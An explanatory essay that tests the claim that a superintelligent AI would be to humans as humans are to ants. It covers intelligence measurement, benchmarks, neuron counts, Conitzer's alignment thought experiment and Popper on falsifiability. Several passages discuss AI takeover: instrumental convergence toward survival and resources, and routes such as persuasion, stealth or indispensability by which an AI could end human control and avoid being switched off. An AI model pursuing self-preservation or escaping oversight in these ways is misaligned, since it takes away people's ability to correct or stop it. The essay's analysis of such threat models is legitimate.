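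Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept a definition of intelligence close to Legg and Hutter's, as the ability to use information to achieve goals in many environments. They object that any way of adding up the results across those environments is arbitrary, as Machines 1 and 2 in the toy case illustrate. If a "Model X" gives some system an intelligence of 3.56, a "Model Y" that is about as plausible will give a very different figure. The objection also affects the idea of an intelligence explosion, because a curve of rapidly growing intelligence needs a single quantity on its vertical axis.

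*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum post, makes much the same point as Hanson against Bostrom's growth formula. The formula needs a single variable for intelligence, and a collection of separate skills doesn't provide one. A commenter calls this a red herring, since an AI could improve several skills at once. The commenter has a point, because an explosion requires only that the skills used in designing AI keep improving one another, even if there is no general scale of intelligence. Whether they would depends on the skills themselves, so arguing over the word "intelligence" can't settle it.

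Kelly goes furthest and calls "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept". His evidence is that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than us at most other things. Kelly is right that no single ranking covers all these animals, but it doesn't follow that we can never rank any two minds.

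In decision theory, one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible situation and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski use this concept to compare actions, but it also works for agents. If we add an agent C to the toy case, with a score of 0.95 in all three environments, it gets 0.83 on machine 1 and 0.65 on machine 2, beating both A and B each time. C would also win with any other positive weights, because it scores higher in every environment. An AI that did better than people at every task would therefore be smarter than people on any reasonable scale, so we would not have to agree on one.

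Kelly also predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", so he seems to accept this kind of comparison, since the prediction can be true or false only if the comparison makes sense. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, he argues that specialists outperform generalists, and he adds that after 200 years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. The advantage of specialists suggests that a general AI will lose to specialized AIs, but it is a weak reason to think that the AI will lose to people, who are also generalists and face the same trade-off. A single AI system could also contain many specialists and pass each task to the right one.

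Still, dominance is a demanding test. Neither A nor B dominates the other, and the same is true of people and current AI models. This may remain true for a long time if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about "strange intelligence". They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as our minds work differently from AI. Genewein and colleagues also expect uneven progress, and say the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. So people who only start worrying about superhuman AI once an AI resembles a person may start too late.

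When an AI's abilities are uneven, a single result is also weak evidence of its general intelligence. Current language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that such tests at best indicate wider abilities in humans, for whom psychologists designed them. A high score does not show that an AI has those abilities. Nor does a single mistake show a general lack of intelligence, whether an AI mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle or a person falls for an optical illusion. The sample claim depends on which weaknesses remain. An AI could still be dangerous if it could not count the letters in a word, but it would be much less dangerous if it lost track of its plans after a week.

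### Tests, ratings and handicaps

Dominance establishes who is better but not by how much, so "far beyond" still needs a measure of the lead on each task. The usual tests measure large leads poorly because their scores have a maximum. If experts score 90 out of 100, no machine can lead them by more than 10 points, and a machine slightly better than the experts may score 100, just like one that is vastly better.

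*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* proposes a partial remedy by converting scores into odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A rise from 50% to 55% moves the odds from 1 to about 1.2, while a rise from 90% to 95% moves them from 9 to 19. The second gain then looks much larger, as it should, because it halves the failures. But the conversion cannot recover information that the test never collected. On a test of 50 questions, a single answer can raise the score from 98% to 100% and the odds from 49 to infinity.

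Head-to-head contests do not have this ceiling. Chess players use the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, in which a win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, that player's expected score is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>)

A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1 ÷ (1 + 0.01) = 0.99. Ratings can also be used to compare players who never meet. If a club player is 800 points below a champion and the champion is 800 points below an engine, the engine is 1,600 points above the club player.

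The chain is necessary because a contest that one side always wins gives only a minimum for that side's lead. If an AI wins 100 games out of 100, we can be fairly confident that its expected score is above 0.97, which means a lead of at least about 600 points. The true lead could be 700 points or 7,000. To find out, we would need opponents of intermediate strength, and those above the human level would have to be other machines.

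Elo ratings have further limits. They suit chess, debating, negotiation and computer security, where one side can beat another, but they are harder to apply to running a hospital. They assume that if X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, then X will usually beat Z, which is not always true. And some games, such as tic-tac-toe, are so simple that skill soon reaches a maximum.

Testers could also measure a large lead with a handicap. Chess masters used to give weaker opponents an extra piece, and testers could give the human side more people or more time until the contest was even. If ten experts needed a month to match what an AI does in a day, that handicap would measure the gap. Genewein and colleagues' definition uses the same idea.

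The *Operational Kardashev-Style Scale* sets two thresholds for superintelligence. The first is the margin from the previous section, which compares an AI's lead over experts with the uncertainty in that lead. The second, coverage, requires the AI to reach that margin in at least 95% of the families of tasks.

The formal rule also requires the margin in every family, which would make the 95% figure redundant. According to a remark beside the rule, the figure is indeed redundant and serves as a reminder. However, only the 95% figure allows for an AI with uneven abilities.

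The scale also rates an AI on ten general abilities, such as planning and memory, and combines the ratings with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when the ratings are uneven. Suppose one AI scores 80 on each of four abilities, while another scores 100 on three and 20 on the fourth. Both have an ordinary average of 80, but the geometric mean is 80 for the first and 67 for the second. The lower score is sensible if the other abilities depend on the weak one and misleading if they don't, so readers are better off seeing all four scores.

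Coverage is the more useful of the two thresholds because it allows a specified number of exceptions. The margin measures the size of a lead poorly, and a win rate or a handicap would be better.

### Where the instruments ran out in 2026

Some of the best tests of AI stopped being informative in 2026. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem on which every AI had failed. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

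The two scores come from slightly different tests. The first was on the original 50 problems, and the second was on a corrected set of 43, which Epoch released in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections cannot explain most of the rise from 5% to nearly 98%, but they show that a hard test's answer key can contain errors, so some of the mistakes counted against a top-scoring model may be errors in the test.

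The research organization METR uses a measure with no fixed maximum. It records how long skilled people need for various tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. This length, called the model's 50% time horizon, describes how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

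By May, METR had estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, it said its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. METR could add longer tasks, but that is expensive. Timing three people on each of ten tasks that take a month of full-time work would mean paying for 30 months of skilled labor.

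Even with enough long tasks, a time horizon would be a poor measure of superintelligence. It depends on how long a person takes to do each task, and there is no such time for a task that no person can do. The horizon can show that an AI is catching up with people on longer and longer work, and forecasters use it for that, but it is little help in measuring how far an AI has surpassed them.

Epoch's and METR's difficulties in measuring AI models are evidence of rapid progress, but not of superintelligence. When a model reaches the top of a test's range, the result shows that its ability is at least that high, but not how much higher.

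Researchers have two ways to keep measuring ability beyond the human level. One is benchmark stitching, which Genewein and colleagues recommend for making forecasts. It uses the scores of models that have taken several tests to place all the tests on a common scale, so that a harder test can take over when models reach the top score on an old one. The scale can extend without limit as long as people can still write harder tests and mark the answers.

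The other way to measure ability beyond the human level is to use problems that nobody has solved. Genewein and colleagues list several mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026, including a proposed proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. Its author wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The examiner doesn't need to know the answer to such a problem, only how to recognize a correct one. This works well in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, but badly for advice on running an economy, because the results may take decades to appear and people will still argue about what caused them.

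### A measurable version of the sample claim

These instruments suggest how to replace the impossible contest in the sample claim with one that people could hold:

"One day an AI will beat teams of ten leading experts in at least nineteen out of twenty intellectual occupations on a published list, including scientific research, programming, persuasion and managing large projects. In each of those nineteen, it will win at least nine out of ten new tasks, even though the experts will have a month for each task and the AI only three days. It will be to us as we are to ants, and it will end human control of the future."

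This version avoids the dispute over a single scale because it never combines results across occupations. It allows one weakness, and it measures the lead by both a win rate and a handicap. The organizers would have to publish the rules in advance and hide from the judges which side did the work. Where possible, they should choose tasks whose results anyone can check, such as whether a program runs or an experiment can be repeated, since judges may not recognize work better than they could do themselves.

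The test would be possible but would take a lot of expert work. An AI whose true win rate was below nine in ten would have less than a 5% chance of winning 29 tasks in a row, so 29 straight wins would be good evidence of a win rate at least that high. That takes 29 × 10 = 290 months of expert work per occupation, or about 480 years for all twenty. Genewein and colleagues' standard would take 200,000 years of work for a single problem. Establishing a win rate of 99 in 100 with the same confidence would take 299 straight wins.

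A practical test has to set a lower bar. An AI could beat ten experts and still lose to 20,000, so a pass would be strong evidence of ability above the human level but weaker evidence of superintelligence. No result would correspond to the gap between people and ants, and the final sentence of the claim would remain untested.

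## Testing the comparison between ants and humans

People who say an AI would be to us as we are to ants usually mean that we could not understand it, that it would not care about us and that we could do nothing to stop it. None of this follows from an AI's ability to beat ten experts at almost everything, so the comparison needs to be tested separately.

### Who compared us to ants, and why

Tim Urban's essay on the blog Wait But Why (2015) arranges animals on a staircase of intelligence, with people only a little above chimpanzees. Urban writes that a chimpanzee can get used to a skyscraper but will never grasp that people built it, because it takes anything so large to be part of nature. He argues that a machine two steps above us would leave us just as baffled. One near the top of the staircase would be "to us as we are to ants", and could spend years trying to teach us the simplest part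 of what it knows without success. Urban concludes that there is "no way to know what ASI will do". The rest of the essay covers what experts think it might do, so he can hardly mean this literally.

The physicist Stephen Hawking used ants to make a different point, that a machine could harm people without malice. In an October 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit, which Tegmark (2015) reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, a teacher complained that the press makes people afraid of evil machines. Hawking agreed that malice was not the danger. He said that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project has nothing against ants but will flood an anthill that lies in the way. He used the same example in his last book, according to the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018). To describe the size of the gap in intelligence,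 he used snails instead, saying that an intelligence explosion might produce machines that exceed us by more than we exceed snails.

The writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris brought the comparison between ants and humans to a larger audience in his 2016 talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He said that people step over ants on the sidewalk, but "annihilate them without a qualm" when they want to put up a building. Davey (2016), who covered the talk for the Future of Life Institute, presented this as Harris's alternative to the armies of malicious robots in films.

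Urban uses ants to illustrate being unable to understand what is happening, while Hawking and Harris use them to illustrate being in the way. Someone who repeats the comparison without saying which point they mean tends to benefit from the persuasiveness of both.

### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy starts with two things that share some features, and concludes that they share a further one. Here it runs:

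1. People are far more intelligent than ants.
2. People disregard the interests of ants, and ants can neither understand people nor stop them.
3. A superintelligence would be far more intelligent than people.
4. So it would disregard our interests, and we could neither understand it nor stop it.

The argument is only as strong as the link between the feature the two cases share and the further feature we infer from it. Researchers test drugs on mice because mice and people share much of the body chemistry on which drugs act. But mice live for only a few years, so they are a poor guide to what a drug does over forty years. Similarly, the comparison with ants works only if the gap in intelligence is why people treat ants as they do and why ants are helpless. If the reason is something else that is absent between an AI and people, the conclusion doesn't apply to them.

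The comparison contains four claims:

- **Size:** the gap would be as large as the one between people and ants.
- **Understanding:** we could not understand the AI.
- **Indifference:** it would not care what happens to us.
- **Power:** we could do nothing about it.

The claim about size is a premise of the analogy, so evidence for it has to come from somewhere else.

### How large would the gap be?

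One way to measure the gap is to count neurons, the cells that carry signals in a brain. Popular accounts give an ant about 250,000. That is a rough figure for many species, but counts for other insects make it plausible. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, found about 199,000 in a fruit fly and between 218,000 and 226,000 in three kinds of mosquito. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives a range of 100,000 to 1,000,000 neurons for most insects.

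For people, the usual figure is 86 billion, which the review *The uniqueness of the human brain* repeats. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody has properly justified it and that the true number could lie anywhere between 61 and 99 billion. With the usual figures, the ratio is:

86,000,000,000 ÷ 250,000 = 344,000

Exponential growth can cover the 344,000-fold difference in neurons between an ant and a person in a few years. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted upward for methods that get more out of the same machines. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would grow 100,000-fold in five years and a million-fold in six, passing 344,000 after about five and a half. The uncertainty in the neuron counts makes little difference to this result. With 99 billion neurons for a person and only 100,000 for an ant, the ratio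 is 990,000, which would take just under six years.

Developers usually spend part of any increase in compute on a larger network and part on more training data, so networks grow more slowly than compute. If developers divide a tenfold increase evenly, each part grows by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times. With that split, the network takes about eleven years to become 344,000 times as large, so six years of growth in compute does not imply that the models of that time will be to today's models as people are to ants.

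Even an accurate ratio of brain sizes would not be a ratio of abilities, because where the neurons are evidently matters as much as how many there are. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number. About 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, which leaves only 6 billion in the rest of the brain. The human cerebral cortex alone has about 16 billion.

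In insects, too, having more neurons doesn't always mean doing more complex work. *Arthropod spatial cognition* reports that a male honeybee has about 1,150,000 brain neurons and a worker about 810,000, even though the workers gather the food and run the hive. Some tiny insects fly, mate and hunt for hosts with 10,000 brain cells or fewer. Ants and fruit flies may have similar totals, but *A single-cell transcriptomic atlas tracking the neural basis of division of labour* found that the cells of the main center for learning and memory make up roughly 24% of a pharaoh ant's brain and only 5% of a fruit fly's.

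Chess gives some idea of how much difference a factor of this size can make. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding points out that computers could beat a novice in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. By then their computing power had grown about a million times, and their programs had also improved. A factor larger than the one between ant and human brains therefore took computers from beating a novice to beating the world champion.

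A ratio of parts can also understate the difference between two species. Our brains are only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, but the difference in what the two species have done is enormous. Neuron counts therefore give no good reason to expect or rule out a gap like the one between people and ants.

Vinding also uses chess to argue that there may be little room for improvement above the human level. The highest rating any person has reached is 2,882, and he cites estimates that perfect play would rate about 3,600. By those estimates, the top player is about 700 points below perfect play but more than 2,500 points above a beginner rated 300. This is a fair reason not to draw all of humanity as one dot at the bottom of a long scale. But chess is a limited game, as Vinding admits. Nobody knows what perfect play would be in biology or politics, or whether it exists.

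Chalmers gives a better argument that there is plenty of room above human intelligence, which is that evolution is unlikely to have only just reached the upper limit. The recent appearance of humans strengthens this argument. On the timescale of evolution, our ancestors began to build cities almost as soon as they were able to, so we may be close to the least intelligent creatures that could build them. A large gap between us and a superintelligence is therefore possible, but not inevitable.

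### Could we understand it?

Some people, most famously the physicist David Deutsch, think that nothing could ever be to us as we are to ants, because a creature either can understand or can't. Their argument starts from the fact that a universal computer can run any program, so with enough time and memory a slow one can do whatever a fast one can. They think people became universal in a similar way when they acquired a language in which they could state any idea and criticize it. Since pen and paper extend our memory, they conclude that a machine's only advantage over us would be speed.

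Vinding makes a similar argument from history. He thinks modern people differ from chimpanzees in two ways. We use a symbolic language to describe things we have never seen, such as the early history of life, and we improve on the tools our ancestors left us. He says each was a step from zero to one, which nobody can take twice. A superintelligence could refine our physics, but it could not repeat the leap from having no physics to having some.

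Vinding quotes Hanson's reply to the suggestion that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson wrote that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem to lack abstract thought altogether, whereas we already have sciences of computation, brains and behavior that apply to many possible minds. Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who considers the most extreme machine he can think of, a computer built around an entire star. Naam can still calculate how much computing it could do, and he knows that signals between two such machines could not travel faster than light, while chimpanzees know nothing comparable about us.

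These are good reasons to reject Urban's "no way to know", but they don't show that nothing is beyond us. The condition "with enough time and memory" is a large one, since an ant's brain might also count as universal if somebody could attach unlimited memory to it. Real people have limited time and memory. At 240 pages a day, one person would need more than 11,000 years to read a proof a billion pages long, and by the end they would have forgotten the beginning.

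We might also lack ideas without noticing. Someone who can write down every whole number may think their number system is complete, even though it has no way to write one half. Vinding's premise is also too weak to support his conclusion. Writing can be invented for the first time only once, but something else equally important may still be to come. Shortly before humans appeared, a chimpanzee able to reason this way could have compared itself with an ant and concluded that the last great step had already happened.

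This part of the dispute may be impossible to settle, because it is hard to say what a person would observe if there were ideas that no person could have. But the danger doesn't depend on whether such ideas exist. A medieval lord had the same kind of brain as the people who first pointed cannon at his walls, and he could have learned to make gunpowder in an afternoon, but that ability didn't help him if nobody had taught him.

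Harris makes the same point using speed. He imagines a machine no smarter than a team of researchers at a good university but a million times faster, which would do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. The figure of a million is the ratio of the speed of electronic circuits to that of brain cells. It again compares components, and a machine that needs many steps for each thought would gain much less. The machine would also have to wait for its experiments, as Kelly argued. But even at a thousandth of Harris's speed, it would do about twenty years of work in a week. People might be able to follow any single result but be unable to check them all.

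"We could not understand it" should therefore become the more modest claim that people may be unable to keep up, whether or not there is anything they could never understand.

### Would it be indifferent to us?

People have some concern for ants, and Harris himself mentions that we sometimes take care not to harm them. Carlsmith's *Killing the ants* describes a household that put off dealing with an infestation partly because people were reluctant to kill the insects. They worried that the most effective poison was slow to act, and wondered whether crushing the ants one by one would be more humane. But their reluctance was weak and had to compete with a wish for a clean kitchen, which is more or less the situation Hawking and Harris fear for humans.

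The comparison with ants doesn't explain where such concern comes from. People are also much more intelligent than dogs, cows, pandas and rats, and we treat them respectively as family, food, national treasures and vermin. If the gap in intelligence determined the treatment, these animals would have more similar lives. How we treat them depends on what we want and on what our ancestors and neighbors taught us to care about. What an AI will want is likewise a separate question from how intelligent it is.

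The clearest flaw in the comparison is that ants did not design or train us. The makers of an AI can try to choose what it learns, test it for kindness to humans and start again if the results are bad. They also train it on human writing, which records what people value, whereas human brains contain no such record of what ants value. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of a book on intelligence, even says that today's models "are human intelligence", because they are a compressed version of what people have collectively thought and written.

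This is an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because someone can understand people's values very well and still harm them, as a confidence trickster does. Training may also fail to produce the aims its makers intended, as people who compare it with evolution argue. But that dispute is about how training works, and the comparison with ants has no bearing on it.

In the same Reddit session, Hawking did give a reason to expect conflict, the instrumental convergence thesis, which he credited to the researcher Steve Omohundro. According to this thesis, a very intelligent AI would probably seek survival and resources whatever its goal, and people could lose their own resources as a result. If the thesis is true, an AI with careless aims is dangerous regardless of how people treat ants, and the comparison with ants can't establish that danger if the thesis is false.

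### Would we be powerless?

Intelligence alone has not made animals powerful. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on an internet forum, objects that people who compare AI's relation to humans with humans' relation to chimpanzees are relying on a single case. Chimpanzees also live alongside lions and leopards, but they don't rule over them and quite often get killed. The writer, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in a region controls it, so something more particular must have happened with humans.

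The commenters mostly agree that humans became powerful because people pass on what they learn, so each generation begins with the knowledge of the previous ones. One commenter quotes the writer David Chapman, who observes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. The great increases in human power came within the last few thousand years, apparently without any increase in inborn intelligence. If that is right, a highly intelligent AI working in isolation is less of a threat than the staircase comparison suggests.

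But an AI would not have to begin where early humans did, because it can absorb most of what people have written down. Other commenters add that a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, while an AI might copy itself, with everything it knows, in minutes. According to the post, it is an open question whether this would amount to a second divide like the one between us and chimpanzees, and its writer has seen no reason to be 90% confident that it would.

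The weaker side may also have something to offer. When people suggest that an AI might trade with us instead of killing us, a common reply is "We don't trade with ants". Grace (2023) thinks this reply is wrong about ants. Ants could do many jobs that we would happily pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, looking for leaks in walls or leaving the kitchen.

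Grace also estimates the price of hiring ants to clean. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms, which costs about $3 if they accept sugar. Grace raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. She estimates that a colony can move 70 grams a day, based on how long meat ants take to strip a carcass. That is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner would cost about $35 an hour. The figures are guesses, but the margin is wide enough for both sides to gain. People couldn't get the work by force, because all they can do to ants is kill them and take their dirt.

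Grace concludes that we don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them. We can't tell them what we want or what we would offer in return, and they might not remember a bargain for five minutes. An AI will be able to talk to us. Trade requires little conversation, so it could still work even if the AI found our ideas crude. A deal as simple as "Go over there and we won't kill you" would be worth a lot to both people and ants.

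Grace acknowledges that ants can do things we can't, while an AI may eventually do everything better than we can, which would make us less useful to it than ants could be to us. She replies that even someone without skills can offer to get out of the way. Her argument shows that ants are a bad example of useless creatures, but not that we would be useful for long.

Horses are a more worrying example because people can communicate with them well enough to give them commands. They worked for us for thousands of years, but their numbers fell sharply in industrial countries once engines became cheaper. Trade protects the weaker side only while its work is worth more than the land and food it uses, or while the stronger side has some other reason to respect its property.

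People have power over AI that neither horses nor ants ever had over people. They own the computers an AI runs on, operate the power stations, and can refuse to build the next model. To end human control, an AI would have to reach a position where it no longer needed people. It might do that by persuasion, by stealth, or by becoming so useful that nobody wants to switch it off. Each of these routes involves steps that we can examine, and the comparison with ants leaves them out.

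Ants are also an odd symbol of total defeat. They never controlled the future, so they had no control to lose, and vast numbers of them are still alive. Carlsmith recalls a house where ants swarmed over the coffee maker every morning and the residents had failed to get rid of them.

### If the ants gave the orders

Suppose the worries about indifference and power are groundless, and the AI is devoted to us and does as we ask. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer argues that this might not be enough if the AI really were to us as we are to ants, because we might be unable to tell it anything sensible to do.

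Nobody can give an example of an option that humans couldn't think of, so Conitzer puts humans in the place of the AI. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and tells the story in seven short "memoirs" by the humans. Success means that the humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. He admits that ants could never bring this about and that humans, unlike AI, evolved. He thinks these flaws don't matter because he is only asking what success would look like.

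In the opening memoir, humans build bridges for their ant colonies and spear anteaters, and this work matters far more to them than their own safety. They are perfectly loyal and never study anything. When the ants begin to die in large numbers, the humans keep building bridges because they don't know about infectious disease.

An obvious fix is to let the humans work out for themselves how to reach their goal. But their goal turns out to be the satisfaction of killing an anteater near a colony, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms. They drop each anteater beside the ants and spear it at once, usually before it eats too many of them. The ants would be better off with no humans at all. We can at least see afterwards what went wrong in the standard warnings about badly chosen goals, such as the machine that turns everything into paperclips, but no one could ever explain the anteater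 farms to the ants.

In several of the memoirs, the humans work under restrictions meant to prevent this. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain what a fungus is, and the colonies die. This resembles proposals for an AI that only answers questions. Humans who may act, but only in ways that ants recognize, lead infected ants away from the nest. They may not use a fungicide because no ant could understand it, and again many colonies collapse.

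In another memoir, the humans may do whatever they like as long as they leave the Ant Hill, a "sacred concept", unchanged. They fill Mars with laboratories, spread through the galaxy and make plans to move the Earth when the sun grows old. The ants stay where they are and never learn what a planet is. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to see other planets, even if their anthills had to change slightly.

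The final memoir is by a junior engineer who builds spaceships for ants. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has studied what ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. It has decided that certain ants should travel at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature, and its wishes might tell us little about those of actual ants. If the Council instead maximized the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

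Not all the memoirs describe disasters. The fungus would presumably have come even without humans, so ants with restricted helpers lose only a cure that they would never have had on their own. Conitzer concedes that people might settle for something like this if they admit what they are giving up. The stories also depend on ants being unable to understand what is happening. A person can say "do nothing irreversible until you have explained it to me", and if Deutsch and Vinding are right, a patient enough AI could comply. Conitzer doubts that we can understand everything important, because a century after the discovery of quantum physics, we still have no good intuitive grasp of it. That is suggestive at best, since physicists still use the theory with great success.

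Most usefully, Conitzer asks why so many talented people work on alignment if their methods would fail for an AI as far above us as we are above ants. He suspects that many have a "more modest" AI in mind, often without saying so. It might be smarter than us in every subject, but a gifted person could almost match it in any one of them after a lifetime of study. It might have a few overwhelming abilities, such as engineering a deadly organism, and be mediocre at other things. Or it might imitate us so well that it becomes dangerous without much understanding. Conitzer finds the second kind more realistic than the first and well worth guarding against.

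A reader can ask anyone who makes the comparison to describe the AI consistently. A speaker can't call it incomprehensible to frighten an audience, then call it a very good engineer to recommend a safety plan. The AI in the measurable version of the sample claim is of the modest kind, since ten experts would sometimes beat it. So is the AI DeepMind describes, which outperforms a large body of experts at work that people recognize.

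### What to put in place of the ants

The comparison illustrates all four claims but provides very little evidence for them. It assumes the size of the gap. It makes the failure to understand vivid, but the better evidence suggests that we would fall behind, and leaves open whether there would be ideas we could never grasp. It does show that a capable agent can destroy a weaker one without malice, so an AI wouldn't have to be evil to hurt us. Whether an AI would disregard us depends on its aims. The comparison also shows that a weaker party can end up with no say, but ants can't bargain with us and had no part in making us, so their position is a poor guide to ours.

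The sample claim is better off without them. The contest with teams of ten experts can keep its list of occupations, its win rate and its time limits, and what the author presumably wanted from the ants can go into plain sentences:

"One day an AI will win the contest against teams of ten leading experts. It will do more work than people can check. Some of its aims will conflict with theirs, and they won't be able to correct it or switch it off, so it will end human control of the future."

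This is less memorable but much easier to argue with. Someone can accept that the AI will outwork its inspectors but doubt that its aims will conflict with ours, or accept both claims and argue that we could still switch the AI off.

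## Asking what would count against the claim

The sample claim no longer mentions ants, but it still begins with "One day". If no AI has won the contest against ten experts by 2100, its author can reply that the day has not come yet. Critics call claims of this kind unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would refute them. Some have made the same charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The charge of unfalsifiability is often correct, but it proves less than critics tend to think.

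### Popper's criterion

In *Conjectures and Refutations*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1962) traces the idea to 1919, when many of his friends in Vienna admired Marx, Freud or the psychologist Alfred Adler and saw confirmation of their theories everywhere. Popper once told Adler about a case that did not seem to fit his theory. Adler, who had not seen the child, immediately attributed the case to feelings of inferiority and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed Adler would now add this case to that experience.

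His complaint was that such a theory could explain anything. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Adler can say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting a rescue. Because the theory fits both acts equally well, neither act is evidence for it.

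Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun bends passing light, so stars seen close to the sun should appear slightly out of place. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed such stars during the eclipse of 1919 and found the shift. If the shift had been absent, the theory would have been false. Popper adds in a footnote that older physics could account for about half of the effect, so the size of the shift mattered as well as its existence.

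Karl Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if it could conflict with some possible observation. Confirmations are easy to collect, so they count only when they come from a test the theory could have failed. Falsifiability also has degrees, and a theory that rules out more is riskier and therefore better.

People who use "unfalsifiable" as an insult usually go further than Popper did. He wanted to separate science from everything else, and he says he was not asking whether a theory is true or meaningful. He thought that nearly all scientific theories began as myths and that much of what Freud and Adler wrote was important, but that they could not claim observations as support for their theories.

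In a later chapter, Popper discusses determinism, the theory that the present state of the world fixes everything that will ever happen. No observation could refute either determinism or its denial. Exactly one of them must be true, so the fact that nobody can refute a theory does not show whether it is true or false.

We can still have good reasons to accept or reject such a theory. Popper imagines someone claiming that a certain Latin formula cures every disease if pronounced correctly. Nobody can try every formula in every pronunciation, but what we know about diseases counts against the claim. For more abstract theories, he suggests asking what problem they were meant to solve and whether a rival solves it better.

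### "Never" and "some day"

Compare two sentences:

- Nobody will ever build a superintelligence.
- Somebody will build a superintelligence some day.

One machine that met an agreed definition would refute the claim that superintelligence will never exist, but no observation could refute the claim that it will exist some day, because it might always come later. Popper's example of a claim of the second kind is that somewhere there is a pearl ten times as large as the next largest. Even a very long search that failed to find it would not refute the claim, since the pearl could be somewhere nobody had looked.

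By Popper's criterion, then, the sceptic's claim is the scientific one, but this has no bearing on which claim is true. Each claim denies the other, so a machine that refuted "never" would also prove "some day". If being unfalsifiable counted against "some day", it would also count in favor of "never", and we would be drawing a conclusion about machines from the form of a sentence. The claim that a cure for cancer exists has the same form as "some day", and nobody thinks it foolish to look for one.

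Adding a date removes the difference. If the sentences end with "by the end of 2076", both can be proved false, and one of them will have been by January 2077. Popper similarly limits his claim about the pearl to the pearls in one box at one moment.

Connecting a bare claim to a theory also helps. Chemists searched in vain for element 72, hafnium, until Niels Bohr used his theory of the atom to predict several of its properties. Similarly, someone who explains how superintelligence will come about, for example by AI systems taking over the design of their successors, gives other people stages to look for.

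### Explaining away a failed prediction

Even when a dated prediction fails, the theory behind it may survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains why, using an argument that the physicist Pierre Duhem made about physics and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended to all knowledge. A theory yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, which are extra premises that its defenders can give up to save it. For the planet Uranus, the argument runs:

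1. Newton's theory and the assumption that there are only seven planets together predict a certain orbit.
2. Astronomers observe a different orbit.
3. So the theory or an assumption is false, but the observation does not tell them which.

When the orbit of Uranus did not fit Newton's theory, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit did not fit the theory either, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan did not exist, and the orbit remained a puzzle until Einstein. Quine concluded that we can keep any belief, whatever happens, if we change enough of our others, even if that means deciding that we are hallucinating.

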